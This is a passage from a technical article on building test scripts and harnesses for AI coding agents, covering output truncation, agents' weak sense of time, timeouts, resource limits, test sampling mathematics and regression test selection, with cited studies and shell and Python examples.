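Piping test output into head, which keeps only the first lines, can end the test run early. Once head has enough lines, it exits, and the operating system normally stops the test program the next time it tries to write. With pipefail set, the pipeline then reports a failure even if every test had passed so far.

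A script can avoid both problems by writing to a file first:

```
./run_tests.sh > logs/run.log 2>&1
status=$?
tail -n 20 logs/run.log
exit $status
```

The first line sends both normal output and error messages to the log. The second saves the exit status before the next command replaces it. The agent sees the same 20 lines as before, but it gets the right status and a complete log, which it can search without running the tests again.

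### Limits in current agent harnesses

Agent harnesses differ widely in how much of a result they pass to the model. OpenDev, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, has a fairly low limit of 8,000 characters. It writes anything longer to a file and gives the model a 500-character preview, the number of lines and characters, and the file path. Bui (2026) explains in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* that early versions kept all output in the conversation, where a single long test run could use 30,000 tokens.

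This, along with short summaries of other results, extended typical sessions from 15–20 turns to 30–40 before the context window overflowed. These figures come from one developer's experience with one product, and longer sessions are not necessarily more successful.

According to Bui, OpenDev's summaries replace command output of more than 100 characters with a note that the command ran and how many lines it printed. This would remove every count and error message from the five-line report. A team whose harness works this way would need to exempt its test commands.

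*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of agents that write engineering simulations, used a 10,000-character limit in two of its harnesses. The table shows how much of the 147,000-character example log fits within various limits.

| Harness or framework | Limit per result | Share of the example log | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| langchain-core 1.6.12 | 500 characters | 0.3% | *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* |
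| OpenDev | 8,000 characters, then a 500-character preview | 0.3% | Bui |
| SimpleAgent and coder-tester | 10,000 characters | 7% | *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* |
| smolagents 1.26.0 | 20,000 characters | 14% | *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* |
| deepagents | 100,000 bytes | 68% | Arjmandi |
| SWE-agent | 100,000 characters | 68% | Kumar |

A team can usually change these default limits, but the person who writes a test script often doesn't know which harness will run it. A report of 290 characters fits within every limit in the table. The langchain-core library, which is widely used for building agents, keeps only the beginning of a long report, so one of 3,000 characters would lose most of its content.

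The cutting rules vary too. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* examined seven agent frameworks. Two cut tool output by position, with langchain-core keeping the start and smolagents dropping the middle. Three did not cut tool output, so only the context window limited its length. One cut only its own tracing data. The last had a component for shell commands that cut output by whole lines and told the model that it had been cut.

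### When the cut removes the evidence

The same researchers measured how a careless cut affects an agent. Their agent looks for the cause of faults they deliberately introduced into running software. Its evidence comes from Linux kernel traces, detailed records of what the operating system did. The agent's context window stayed nearly empty in all 720 runs.

The harness nevertheless converted each tool result to JSON, a text format that puts named fields inside nested brackets, and kept only the first 6,000 characters. This shortened 3,827 of the 11,189 results, all of which became invalid JSON that a program could no longer read.

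The tools listed their fields in the same order every time, so truncation always removed the same ones. Some results contained two lists of containers. Across 742 calls, the list near the start reached the model 99.3% of the time and the later list 4.7%. Faults in newly started processes showed up in the early list, while faults in containers that were already running showed up only in the later one. Out of 60, the agent scored 40 to 55 on faults in new processes and 0 to 24 on faults in containers that were already running.

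A JSON test report has the same weakness if it lists passed tests before failed ones, because cutting a long report would remove the failures first.

This kind of defect is easy to miss. In a separate set of 864 recorded results, only 2.5% of calls exceeded the limit, but half of the calls that listed processes did. Cutting by position made every result above the limit invalid, while cutting by whole records kept them all valid. In a trace from a real deployment with 21 containers, the original rule delivered 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late one.

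The match between missing data and wrong answers doesn't prove that one caused the other. Faults in containers that are already running may be harder to find. When the researchers first repaired the cut, they also gave the agent two new analysis tools, so any improvement could have come from those. To test the cut alone, they reintroduced it and kept the agent, model, tools and tasks the same. The agent analysed five recordings of faults in new processes, three times each.

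With the repaired harness, the agent named the right process in 14 of 15 runs and made a median of 53 tool calls. With the original cut, it was right in all 15 runs but made a median of 68 calls. A third version kept the cut and also reversed the order of the fields. The agent was again right every time but made 76 calls. The number of computations it ran rose from 18 to 32 and then 36, although it found no more evidence. Input tokens rose by only 5% and 14%. Reversing the fields without cutting anything did not increase the work, so the cut caused the increase.

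The researchers had expected the reversed order to remove the list that contained the faulty process, and accuracy to fall as a result. The list did disappear, but the agent found the process another way. The faulty process caused 14% of all kernel events, more than any other, so it appeared in the first rows of every sorted table the agent made, and the cut kept those rows. The researchers now argue that a cut first makes the agent do extra work, and lowers accuracy only if the agent has no other route to the answer.

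Their evidence for such a loss of accuracy was less conclusive. On the trace from the real deployment, where the faulty container did not stand out, the agent was right in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and 0 of 5 with the original cut. If the cut made no difference, all three correct answers would still fall in the repaired group about 12% of the time, by a rough calculation. The three wrong answers in that group were also not caused by missing data.

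The study covers one harness, one model and one kind of task, with only five recordings for each type of fault. The researchers also wrote the faulty cut themselves. They had to replace their first scoring program because it gave points for any mention of the right answer, so one configuration scored 14 out of 15 instead of 2.

They did not test an agent that builds software and runs tests. Such an agent can usually rerun a single failing test to get the missing information, so cutting the output seems more likely to cause extra work than a wrong diagnosis. Rerunning may not work for a failure that occurs only occasionally, and if the cut removed the only record of it, the agent might never see it again.

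### Telling the agent what is missing

An agent can look for missing output only if it knows that something is missing. Kumar examined what agents did after a harness cut a result, which happened 518 times in 56,164 observations. In 468 cases, the harness's notice of the cut included advice, such as narrowing the search with grep. Agents narrowed their next request in 76.9% of these cases and in 44.0% of the 50 cases without advice. No agent repeated the identical command, and only one ended its run after a notice with advice.

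The difference is large, but Kumar did not assign the notices at random, so the two kinds may have appeared in different tools or situations. The data also don't show whether the agents found what they needed. Still, a sentence of advice is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add.

The advice has to match what the agent can do. OpenDev's main agent can start helper agents, so its notice suggests having one of them search the file. Helpers can't start other helpers, so their notice suggests searching the file in portions. Bui added this distinction because helpers would otherwise try to delegate the search without a tool for doing so. The last line of the example report is enough for any agent that can run grep, because it gives the path and explains how failures are marked in the log.

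An agent may not use output that is stored in a file. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* cites earlier work in which agents rarely used tools for recalling stored output. It also cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which moving tool output from the conversation to a file lowered accuracy with some models but not others. These findings are a good reason to put the most important facts in the printed report and leave only the details to the file.

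Joshi's rule for harnesses is that every result the model sees should be non-empty and limited in size, and that the full output should remain retrievable. Joshi also notes that a saved file can contain secrets. Test logs sometimes include passwords or access keys from the environment, and if an agent commits its logs to the shared repository, those secrets stay in its history. If each session runs in a new container, as in Carlini's project, a log saved only inside that container may disappear with it, so anything the next session needs should go into the progress file.

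### Recording the size of the original output

To choose a good limit, a team needs to know how often its harness cuts output. Arjmandi's comparison of harnesses shows how an experiment can fail without that information. The neutral harness, deepagents, allowed 100,000 bytes per result by default. To test whether this limit contributed to the harness's higher cost, Arjmandi repeated 12 tasks with a limit of 30,000 bytes, closer to what the vendors' own harnesses allow. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted every task once.

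The results don't establish whether cost rose or fell. For Opus, the 95% interval for the change in cost ran from a saving of about 19% to an increase of 6%, and for GPT-5.5 from a saving of 20% to an increase of 53%. The repeat also took place on a different day, with fewer runs in parallel.

Arjmandi could not tell whether the lower limit had ever cut a result. The study saved only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so one of 3,000 bytes looked the same in the records as one of 90,000. In the first version of the paper, Arjmandi still concluded that the limit was not the reason for the higher cost. Arjmandi withdrew that conclusion in September 2026 and now calls the test inconclusive.

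For every tool call, the harness should record the length of the original output and whether it cut that output. An ordinary conversation log can't replace this record because it contains only what the model received. With the record, a team can see which commands regularly exceed the limit and change them to print less.

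## Agents that cannot tell how long things take

A test run that prints only five lines can still take up hours of an agent's time. Carlini found that his agents, left alone, kept running tests instead of making progress. Regehr (2026), who builds tools for software developers, writes in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* that, in his experience, coding agents kill slow tools too early but also wait a long time for tools that will never finish.

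An agent running compiler tests can easily stop too early or wait too long. If a full run takes 20 minutes and the agent stops it after two, it gets an incomplete result and may start again from the beginning. But if the new compiler mistranslates the condition that ends a loop, the compiled test program runs forever and waiting is pointless. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs to know how long the run should take and how long it has been going, and by default it knows neither.

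### Why a model has no clock

A model computes only when it receives a prompt, so it does nothing while a test command runs. Its next prompt contains the same text whether the command took two seconds or two hours, unless the harness or the command adds a time.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that a model learns from its training data how long people take over many tasks, and its prompt may include the current time, but it has no access to its own speed or to the time that passes while it writes. In the paper's example, 200 tokens of code take 4 seconds on a data-centre GPU, 8 through an online service and 20 on a consumer graphics card. Some providers also sell one model at several speeds. Even a model that had learned its usual speed in training would therefore often be wrong about its current speed.

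### Guessing how long a task takes

Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate, in seconds, how long they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, guessed too low, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the real duration. GPT-5's estimates rose with the real durations (a correlation of 0.55), while those of the open models showed no significant relationship.

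The models also had to say which of two tasks would take longer, on 26 pairs chosen to defeat simple rules of thumb. They were right 46 to 58% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be. In 11 of the pairs, the task that looked harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 got only two of these right. Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judges duration by difficulty. It may, but the result could also be chance. A model guessing at random would get two or fewer right about 3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four such models would do so is roughly 12%. The differences in duration were also small. In one pair the tasks took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds, a gap that hardly matters for planning a test run.

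In the most relevant test, an agent used a shell, Python and a text editor to do six longer tasks. Estimates made beforehand were off by a factor of 5 to 10. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for tasks that had taken ten minutes. For single replies it had overestimated, giving 42 seconds for replies that took 8. An agent that mistakes ten minutes for 30 seconds has little reason to stop what it is doing. This fits Carlini's experience, but six tasks is a small sample.

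In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three newer models on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. They ran Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, both command-line agents that programmers use. They removed the benchmarks' own time limits and measured each run with a timer that the agent could not see or change. The agents could still look up the time with an ordinary command, and they had a clock tool for tasks that consisted only of questions.

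In one experiment, each agent predicted how long a task would take, and a separate session then did the task with no time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median time taken was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Individual forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too long. In a preliminary study with Sol and Opus 5, letting the agents read documentation or try things out in a sandbox before answering did not make their forecasts more accurate.

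Agents found it much easier to estimate how long finished work had taken, because a session usually contains evidence of its own length, such as log timestamps and tool run times. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko continued the sessions of 23 finished tasks and asked the agents how long the work had taken. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the transcripts, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and to about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions, and without those the factors were between 1.4 and 2.0. The stripped transcripts also lacked the model's reasoning, so the missing time cues may not explain the whole change. Still, the agents seem to have worked out the time from their transcripts instead of sensing it.

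### Working for a set time

In the main experiment, each agent received every task three times, each time with an added instruction to work on it for the full length of a different period. The three periods were usually each four times as long as the one before, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Only four tasks had periods longer than 8.3 hours, and the longest period was 60 hours.

| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as much |
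|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was told to work. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requested times and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It followed the time instruction better on open-ended work, such as optimising a program, where there is always something left to improve. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks, running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, and most of the difference between the models remained. Astra ended 27% of runs on time in Claude Code, compared with 61% in Codex, but the swapped runs went through a different provider, which may account for part of the drop.

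All of these agents could read a clock, but that alone does not keep an agent on time. An agent can check the time only between steps, and a single step may be long. Fable was asked to take 75 seconds on one chemistry question, but it reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock. It then started counting the 75 seconds from that reading and answered after 15 minutes.

Some of the runs behind Astra's good record also included idle time. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks that involved tools. In 11, the agent was still improving its result near the end or had a necessary job running. In 24 it rechecked earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a sleep command until the time was up.

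Longer periods seldom led to better work. When the researchers compared each task's longest period with its shortest, typically a sixteenth as long, the score was the same on nearly two thirds of tasks, higher on about a quarter, and lower on the remaining 13% or so. Each run happened only once, so some of the gains, like some of the losses, were presumably luck. Longer periods did help on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

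### What the agent does with the time it sees

An agent that can see the time still has to adapt its behaviour to it. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested this with simulated job negotiations. Two copies of a model had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on a contract, and each message used up time in proportion to its length. In one version, the agents were told the time limit only at the start. In the other, every message also stated the seconds left.

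With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. Offers were about equally good with and without the countdown, but the agents accepted them far more often when they could see it. The same model reached a deal in 98 to 100% of negotiations when the limit was a number of turns, so it could bargain well under a limit it could count. Five of ten model configurations improved by a statistically significant amount with the countdown, and some closed almost no deals with or without it.

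Sehgal and colleagues then tried to find out what made the countdown work. Repeating the original time limit at every turn helped two models a little and a third not at all. They also told the agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move, with very different results:

| Model | Deals with the time limit stated once | Deals with a countdown | Deals when the agent tracks time itself |
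|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 35% | 14% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better than with the countdown when it was given a fixed reminder that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency, even though the reminder did not include the time left. So part of the problem was that the model did not become more willing to settle as time ran out. This finding may not carry over to programming, because a negotiator facing a deadline should usually settle sooner, but a coding agent that hurries may skip its tests.

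A coding agent also has to judge whether an old result still holds, for example if it ran the tests an hour ago and other agents have since merged changes. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of decision in 1,864 conversations about matters such as share prices, bookings and published regulations. Each conversation ended with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. The researchers varied the time before that question, had at least five people judge each case, and kept the 3,016 cases on which the judges clearly agreed.

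The score was the average of how often a model called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they did not. Random guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none exceeded 65%. Most models called tools more often when they saw timestamps, including when people thought it unnecessary. In a simpler version, the researchers stated the elapsed time so that the models didn't have to calculate it, but the scores barely improved. The written reasoning of the Qwen3 models may explain why, since fewer than 4% of the passages mentioned a timestamp.

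A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini considerably, but did little for most others. Further training on such decisions greatly improved the small open models that the researchers could train. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A readable clock largely solves the problem of knowing how long something has taken. It also helps some models keep to a deadline, but it helps much less with forecasting, judging whether a result is out of date, or using the remaining time well. None of these experiments measured whether an agent stops a slow test run at the right moment, so support for the following remedies comes partly from Carlini's and Regehr's experience and from how the agent loop works.

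### Time limits that don't depend on the agent

The most reliable remedy is to take the decision away from the model and have the test harness set a time limit on each test and another on the whole run. Suppose a suite runs 1,000 tests one after another, normally takes 20 minutes, and has a limit of 10 seconds per test. If one test hangs, the run takes at most 10 seconds longer. But if a bad change makes every test hang, the run can last 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, so it needs its own limit.

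On Linux, the timeout command can enforce it:

```
start=$(date +%s)
timeout 2400 ./run_tests.sh > logs/run.log 2>&1
status=$?
echo "ran for $(( $(date +%s) - start )) s, limit 2400 s"
if [ $status -eq 124 ]; then
  echo "ERROR stopped at the time limit, some tests did not run"
fi
exit $status
```

The `timeout` command stops the test script after 2,400 seconds and returns status 124, so the wrapper can report to the agent that the run was incomplete. Without that message, the agent could easily mistake the missing tests for failures or passes. Some programs ignore the first request to stop, so the option `-k 10` kills them ten seconds later.

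Many agent harnesses limit how long a single command may run. If that limit is shorter than the test run, the harness stops every run early, and the agent may never see a complete result. The test script therefore needs its own, shorter time limit, so that it has time to print its report before the harness stops it.

Time limits take almost no effort to set up, but a limit that is too short makes correct programs fail. The test report should list timeouts separately from wrong answers because they need different fixes.

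### Putting times into the text

The wrapper's line about the running time is perhaps 15 tokens long. An agent harness can include a similar line in every observation, with the current time and the duration of the command. Over 100 turns, these lines add about 1,500 tokens to the conversation. The line has to go at the end, with the new observation, because a clock at the top of the prompt would change on every turn and lose the caching discount.

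The agent also needs an expected duration to compare with the elapsed time. Regehr recommends giving specific advice about long-running tools in the project's documentation. For the example suite, the advice might be that a full run takes about 20 minutes, that the agent should not stop it sooner, and that the script will end by itself after 40. This addresses both of his complaints. Cheng and colleagues' results also support specific advice, since rules with examples helped at least some models and a vague reminder did not.

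Written durations become outdated as a suite grows or moves to another machine. A script can avoid this by recording how long each run takes and printing the median of the last few runs when it starts. An agent may still not follow the instructions. Regehr warns that agents sooner or later take shortcuts, and he advises watching the agent use its tools successfully several times in a row before starting a long unattended run. When the agent goes wrong, he adds the correction to a file that later sessions will read.

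### Progress lines and background jobs

Carlini's test harness prints its progress only occasionally, to avoid filling the context window. It also has a --fast option that shortens the wait by running a small sample of the tests.

In a simple agent loop, the harness passes on output only when the command ends, so progress lines don't reach the model during the run. They are useful mainly when a run stops early. "60% done after 38 minutes" shows that the suite was slow, whereas a run stuck at 12% for half an hour probably has a test that hangs. One line for every tenth of the suite is enough to distinguish these cases.

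To see progress while the tests are still running, the agent has to start them in the background and check the log from time to time, which programmers call polling:

```
./run_tests.sh > logs/run.log 2>&1 &
sleep 240; tail -n 1 logs/run.log
```

The first line starts the tests and returns immediately. The second, which the agent sends as a separate command, waits four minutes and prints the latest progress line. The agent can then repeat the second command, stop the tests or do something else while they run.

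Each check is another call to the model, and its price depends on how often the agent checks. Take the 100,000-token conversation with Claude Opus 5.5 again, where the input for a call costs about $0.02 within five minutes of the last one and about $0.50 after that. For a test run of one hour, the approximate input costs are as follows, leaving out the small amount of text that each check adds:

| How the agent waits | Calls | Cost |
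|---|---|---|
| One wait of an hour | 1 | $0.50 |
| A check every 10 minutes | 6 | $3.00 |
| A check every 4 minutes | 15 | $0.30 |
| A check every 10 seconds | 360 | $7.20 |

Checking every four minutes costs less than not checking, because each check keeps the conversation in the cache. An agent that picks its own interval has no way to find this out, so the interval belongs in the instructions.

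If the agent edits the source code while tests are running in the background, the results may come from a mixture of old and new code, so the tests should run on a separate copy. The exit status of a background job can also get lost, because many harnesses start a new shell for each command. The test script can write the status to a file as its last step, and the agent should treat the run as unfinished until that file exists.

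### Time budgets

A person can also give the agent a time budget for the whole task. AgentTime asked agents to work for a full period, and some filled the time by sleeping or rechecking finished work. For most programming tasks, it is probably better to state a maximum and say that the agent may stop when the work is done, though the study did not test that wording. A stated budget also doesn't replace an externally enforced limit, because the least punctual agent typically missed its requested time by a factor of nearly three.

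A budget in countable units may work better than one in minutes. The negotiating agents that Sehgal and colleagues tested handled turn limits almost perfectly and time limits badly. An agent can check a limit such as "at most three full test runs before you commit" by reading its own conversation. A count doesn't limit how long each run takes, so each run also needs a time limit.

An agent may lose unsaved work when an outside limit ends its session. In Arjmandi's comparison of harnesses, some agents were still working at the time limit although their code already passed the hidden tests. An agent that commits each working version loses little when the session ends without warning.

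### Slow and small machines

Whether a program finishes within a time limit depends on the machine as well as the program, so a correct program can fail on a slow machine. Memory can cause the same kind of false failure, and most of the available measurements concern memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Container errors caused as many as 6% of tasks to fail, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability.

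The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system reserved exactly that amount and killed any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The service behind the official leaderboard was more lenient. Anthropic then ran the same model and harness under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit.

With three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but scores did not change by more than chance would explain. Most of the agents that had hit the limit were not on the way to a correct solution anyway. Removing the limit entirely reduced errors by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the score by almost 4 points, because agents could then succeed with methods that use more resources. On a statistics task, for instance, some models began by installing a large set of Python libraries, which under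 tight limits used up the memory before they had written any code. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory. In total, the score was 6 points higher without limits than under the strict ones.

On SWE-bench the effect was smaller. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. A single run would not reveal a difference that small. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that scores from single runs vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points by chance alone. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the entries ran on comparable machines.

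There is less evidence about time limits themselves. Anthropic says they matter in some configurations but did not vary them. Its staff also noticed, but did not measure, that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy. Terminal-Bench adjusted the time, processor and memory limits of its tasks for version 4.0 and reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. But the update also repaired some tasks and removed others, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new limits alone.

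The method behind that update is useful for any test suite. Its developers ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the final results. For a compiler's tests, a team can run the suite repeatedly with a trusted compiler and set each test's limit at several times its slowest run. Unless speed is part of the requirement, the limit has to leave room for a new compiler that produces correct but slow programs, as Carlini's did.

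The margin also has to cover busy periods. If 16 agents test on the same machine, each run may take much longer than it would alone. A limit on processor time, which `ulimit -t` sets in Bash, is less sensitive to this because it counts only the time the processor spends on the test. It can't catch a program that waits forever without computing anything, so the harness still needs the ordinary time limit. Before reporting a timeout as a failure, the harness can rerun the test once when the machine is quiet.

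## Running a sample of the tests

A time limit stops a test run that hangs, but a suite that runs normally can still take 20 minutes each time an agent checks a small edit. Carlini's test script has a --fast option, on by default, that runs a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent gets the same sample every time, but agents on different machines get different samples. A 10% sample of a 20-minute suite takes about two minutes, as long as no single test is much slower than the others.

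Carlini says that the agents together still cover all the files this way, and that each agent can "perfectly identify regressions" (changes that break something that worked before). Both claims depend on details he doesn't give.

### How much a sample catches

Suppose a change breaks k tests, and the script includes each test in the sample with probability p. The sample leaves out any one broken test with probability 1 − p, and all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that the agent sees at least one failure is therefore

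1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Tests the change breaks | Chance that a 10% sample catches it | Chance that a 1% sample catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 7 | 52% | 7% |
| 22 | 90% | 20% |
| 69 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 230 | nearly 100% | 90% |

These figures are exact if the script decides independently whether to run each test. If it draws exactly 100 tests out of 1,000, the chances are slightly higher.

Samples work well for catching mistakes that break many tests. If an edit to the parser breaks 200 tests, a 1% sample catches it 87% of the time, and the run takes about 12 seconds. But a mistake in how the compiler shifts negative numbers may break only three tests, and a 10% sample misses all three 73% of the time.

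The formula also assumes that the script samples individual tests. Carlini writes about covering files, so his script may have sampled whole test files. Tests in the same file often cover the same feature and tend to break together. If all 22 broken tests are in one file, a 10% sample of files catches the change 10% of the time instead of 90%.

An agent trying to fix a particular test has to run that test by name, whether or not it is in the sample, because the sample only checks for side effects.

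### Why the sample has to stay the same

Suppose the compiler passes 900 of the 1,000 tests, and the script draws 100 new tests for every run. On average, 90 of them pass, but the number varies from run to run with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 900/999) ≈ 2.8

even if nobody touches the code. The difference between two runs varies more, with a standard deviation of about 4. An agent that sees 92 passes before an edit and 87 after it has learned almost nothing. A change that breaks 20 tests lowers the expected number of passes by only 2, so it would usually disappear in this noise.

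With a fixed sample, the same change breaks at least one of the agent's tests about 88% of the time. If the tests always give the same result for the same code, every new failure is real. The agent can compare its results with those of its previous run without knowing anything about the other 900 tests.

The disadvantage of a fixed sample is that if a broken test is outside it, the agent will never see that test fail, however often it runs --fast. A script can avoid this by drawing a new sample each time, comparing the results by test name with those stored from the last full run, and reporting any tests that used to pass and now fail. Ten new 10% samples miss a single broken test only 35% of the time. This method needs regular full runs to keep the stored results current, which Carlini's simpler design doesn't need.

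Even a fixed sample identifies regressions perfectly only if it contains no flaky tests, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code. If each of 100 sampled tests fails at random in 1% of runs, 63% of runs contain at least one false alarm. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *PerfAgent*, where an agent speeds up existing Python libraries. Before the agent started, they ran each library's tests five times, in a different random order each time, and dropped every test that failed at least once. Five runs have a 97% chance of exposing a test that fails half the time, but only a 41% chance of exposing one that fails a tenth of the time. They also dropped tests that always failed, which makes sense for a finished library but not for an unfinished compiler, where those tests represent the remaining work.

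An agent that has just merged other agents' changes may find new failures in its sample that its own edits did not cause. It can distinguish these from failures caused by its next edits by running the sample once right after merging, before editing anything.

### What sixteen agents cover between them

If 16 agents each run a fixed, independent 10% sample of the tests, the chance that no agent runs a particular test is 0.9 to the power 16, or about 19%. Together the agents cover about 81% of the tests, so roughly 185 tests in a suite of 1,000 never run. With 1% samples, they cover only about 15%. Carlini's statement that the agents cover all the files therefore can't be strictly true if their samples are independent and never change.

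The agents could still have covered all the tests between them if their samples changed between sessions. Carlini doesn't say whether an agent kept its seed, the number that determines its random choices, from one session to the next. Each session began in a new container, so a seed based on the container would have changed every time, while one based on the agent's number would not. With new 10% samples for every session, 16 agents would cover about 97% of the tests after two sessions each and 99.4% after three. With 1% samples, they would need about 29 sessions each to reach 99%. The project had nearly 2,000 sessions, about 125 per agent, so even new 1% samples would almost certainly have covered everything by the end.

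A new seed for each session keeps most of the benefit of a fixed sample, because the agent can still compare runs within the session. A short Python function is enough to choose the tests:

```
import hashlib

def in_sample(test_name, seed, fraction):
    text = f"{seed}:{test_name}".encode()
    number = int.from_bytes(hashlib.sha256(text).digest()[:8], "big")
    return number < fraction * 2**64
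```

The function combines the seed (for example, "agent7-session12") with the test's name and computes a hash, a number between 0 and 2⁶⁴ that looks random but is always the same for the same text. With a fraction of 0.1, the test runs if its hash falls in the lowest tenth of that range.

When someone adds a test, hashing leaves the decision about every other test unchanged, whereas shuffling the list with a fixed seed and taking the first 100 can change the whole sample. For the same seed, the 10% sample includes the 1% sample, so the agent can switch between them and still compare results. Python's built-in hash function is unsuitable because, by default, it gives different numbers for the same text each time Python starts, so the sample would change on every run without warning.

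A team that wants guaranteed coverage can divide the tests by number. All agents use the same seed, and the script assigns tests by the last digit of their numbers, so agent 7 runs the tests whose numbers end in 7. With 16 agents numbered 0 to 15, agents 0 to 9 cover every test, and agents 10 to 15 repeat the digits 0 to 5. For 1% runs, the script can use the last two digits and give each agent a new pair every session, so 16 agents cover all 100 pairs in seven sessions.

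This division works only if every agent runs its share. Some of Carlini's agents had other jobs, such as maintaining the documentation, and may have tested less often. If the only agent responsible for the digit 8 rarely runs tests, a tenth of the suite is rarely checked. Independent random samples overlap, so losing one agent matters less.

### Choosing tests by what changed

A random sample ignores what the agent has edited. If an agent changes the code that handles dates, the tests for dates are much more likely to break than the tests for file compression. Choosing tests based on what changed is called regression test selection, and programmers have used it for decades.

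An agent could choose which tests to run, but some agents have chosen poorly. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) examined the records of five bug-fixing agents on SWE-bench Verified. They counted a test file as relevant if it contained tests that the benchmark uses to check for regressions. An agent called MASAI ran existing tests on more than 85% of tasks, but relevant ones in only 4% of cases. Agentless, which asks a model to filter the list of tests beforehand, ran relevant ones in 45% of cases. AutoCodeRover ran relevant ones in 100% of cases because it runs all the tests by default.

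These agents used GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models probably choose tests better. Agents also solved a larger share of tasks when they ran at least one relevant test. The tests may not be the reason, because an agent that understands a bug is more likely both to find the right tests and to fix the bug.

#### A map from code to tests

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) gives the agent a list to search instead of leaving the choice of tests to its judgement. The tool reads a Python project without running it and records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which tests belong to which code. It links tests to code mostly by name, so test_dates.py goes with dates.py, and uses the folder structure when several files match.

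The tool then scores each test, basing 70% of the score on the type of link and 30% on how reliable that link is. A test that directly exercises the changed code scores 0.97. A test linked to the changed file as a whole scores 0.71, one that reaches the changed code through other functions 0.66, and one that only imports the changed file 0.49. By default, the tool keeps at most 50 tests. It writes the result to a text file, which the agent searches with grep after making its fix. The agent's instructions, in a 20-line file, are to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

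In the main experiment, Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model running on consumer hardware, attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Alonso and colleagues compared the model's normal instructions with two alternatives. One was an instruction to write tests before the code, a practice called test-driven development. The other added the test map and the short instruction file.

| | Normal instructions | Test-driven instructions | Test-driven instructions and test map |
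|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Tasks without a patch | 14% | 25% | 26% |
| Previously passing tests that broke | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Alonso and colleagues emphasise the third row, in which the map cuts regressions by 70% and the test-driven instructions alone make them worse. But the share of patches that broke something did not fall, and a few tasks in which every test broke explain most of the differences in the third row. With normal instructions, the agent broke all 322 tests of one task and all 80 of another. With the map, it broke 12 of the 322 and submitted no patch for the other task. Without those two tasks, the agent broke 1.8% of tests with normal instructions and 1.7% with the map. Under the test-driven instructions, four tasks in which every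 test broke account for 683 of the 799 failures.

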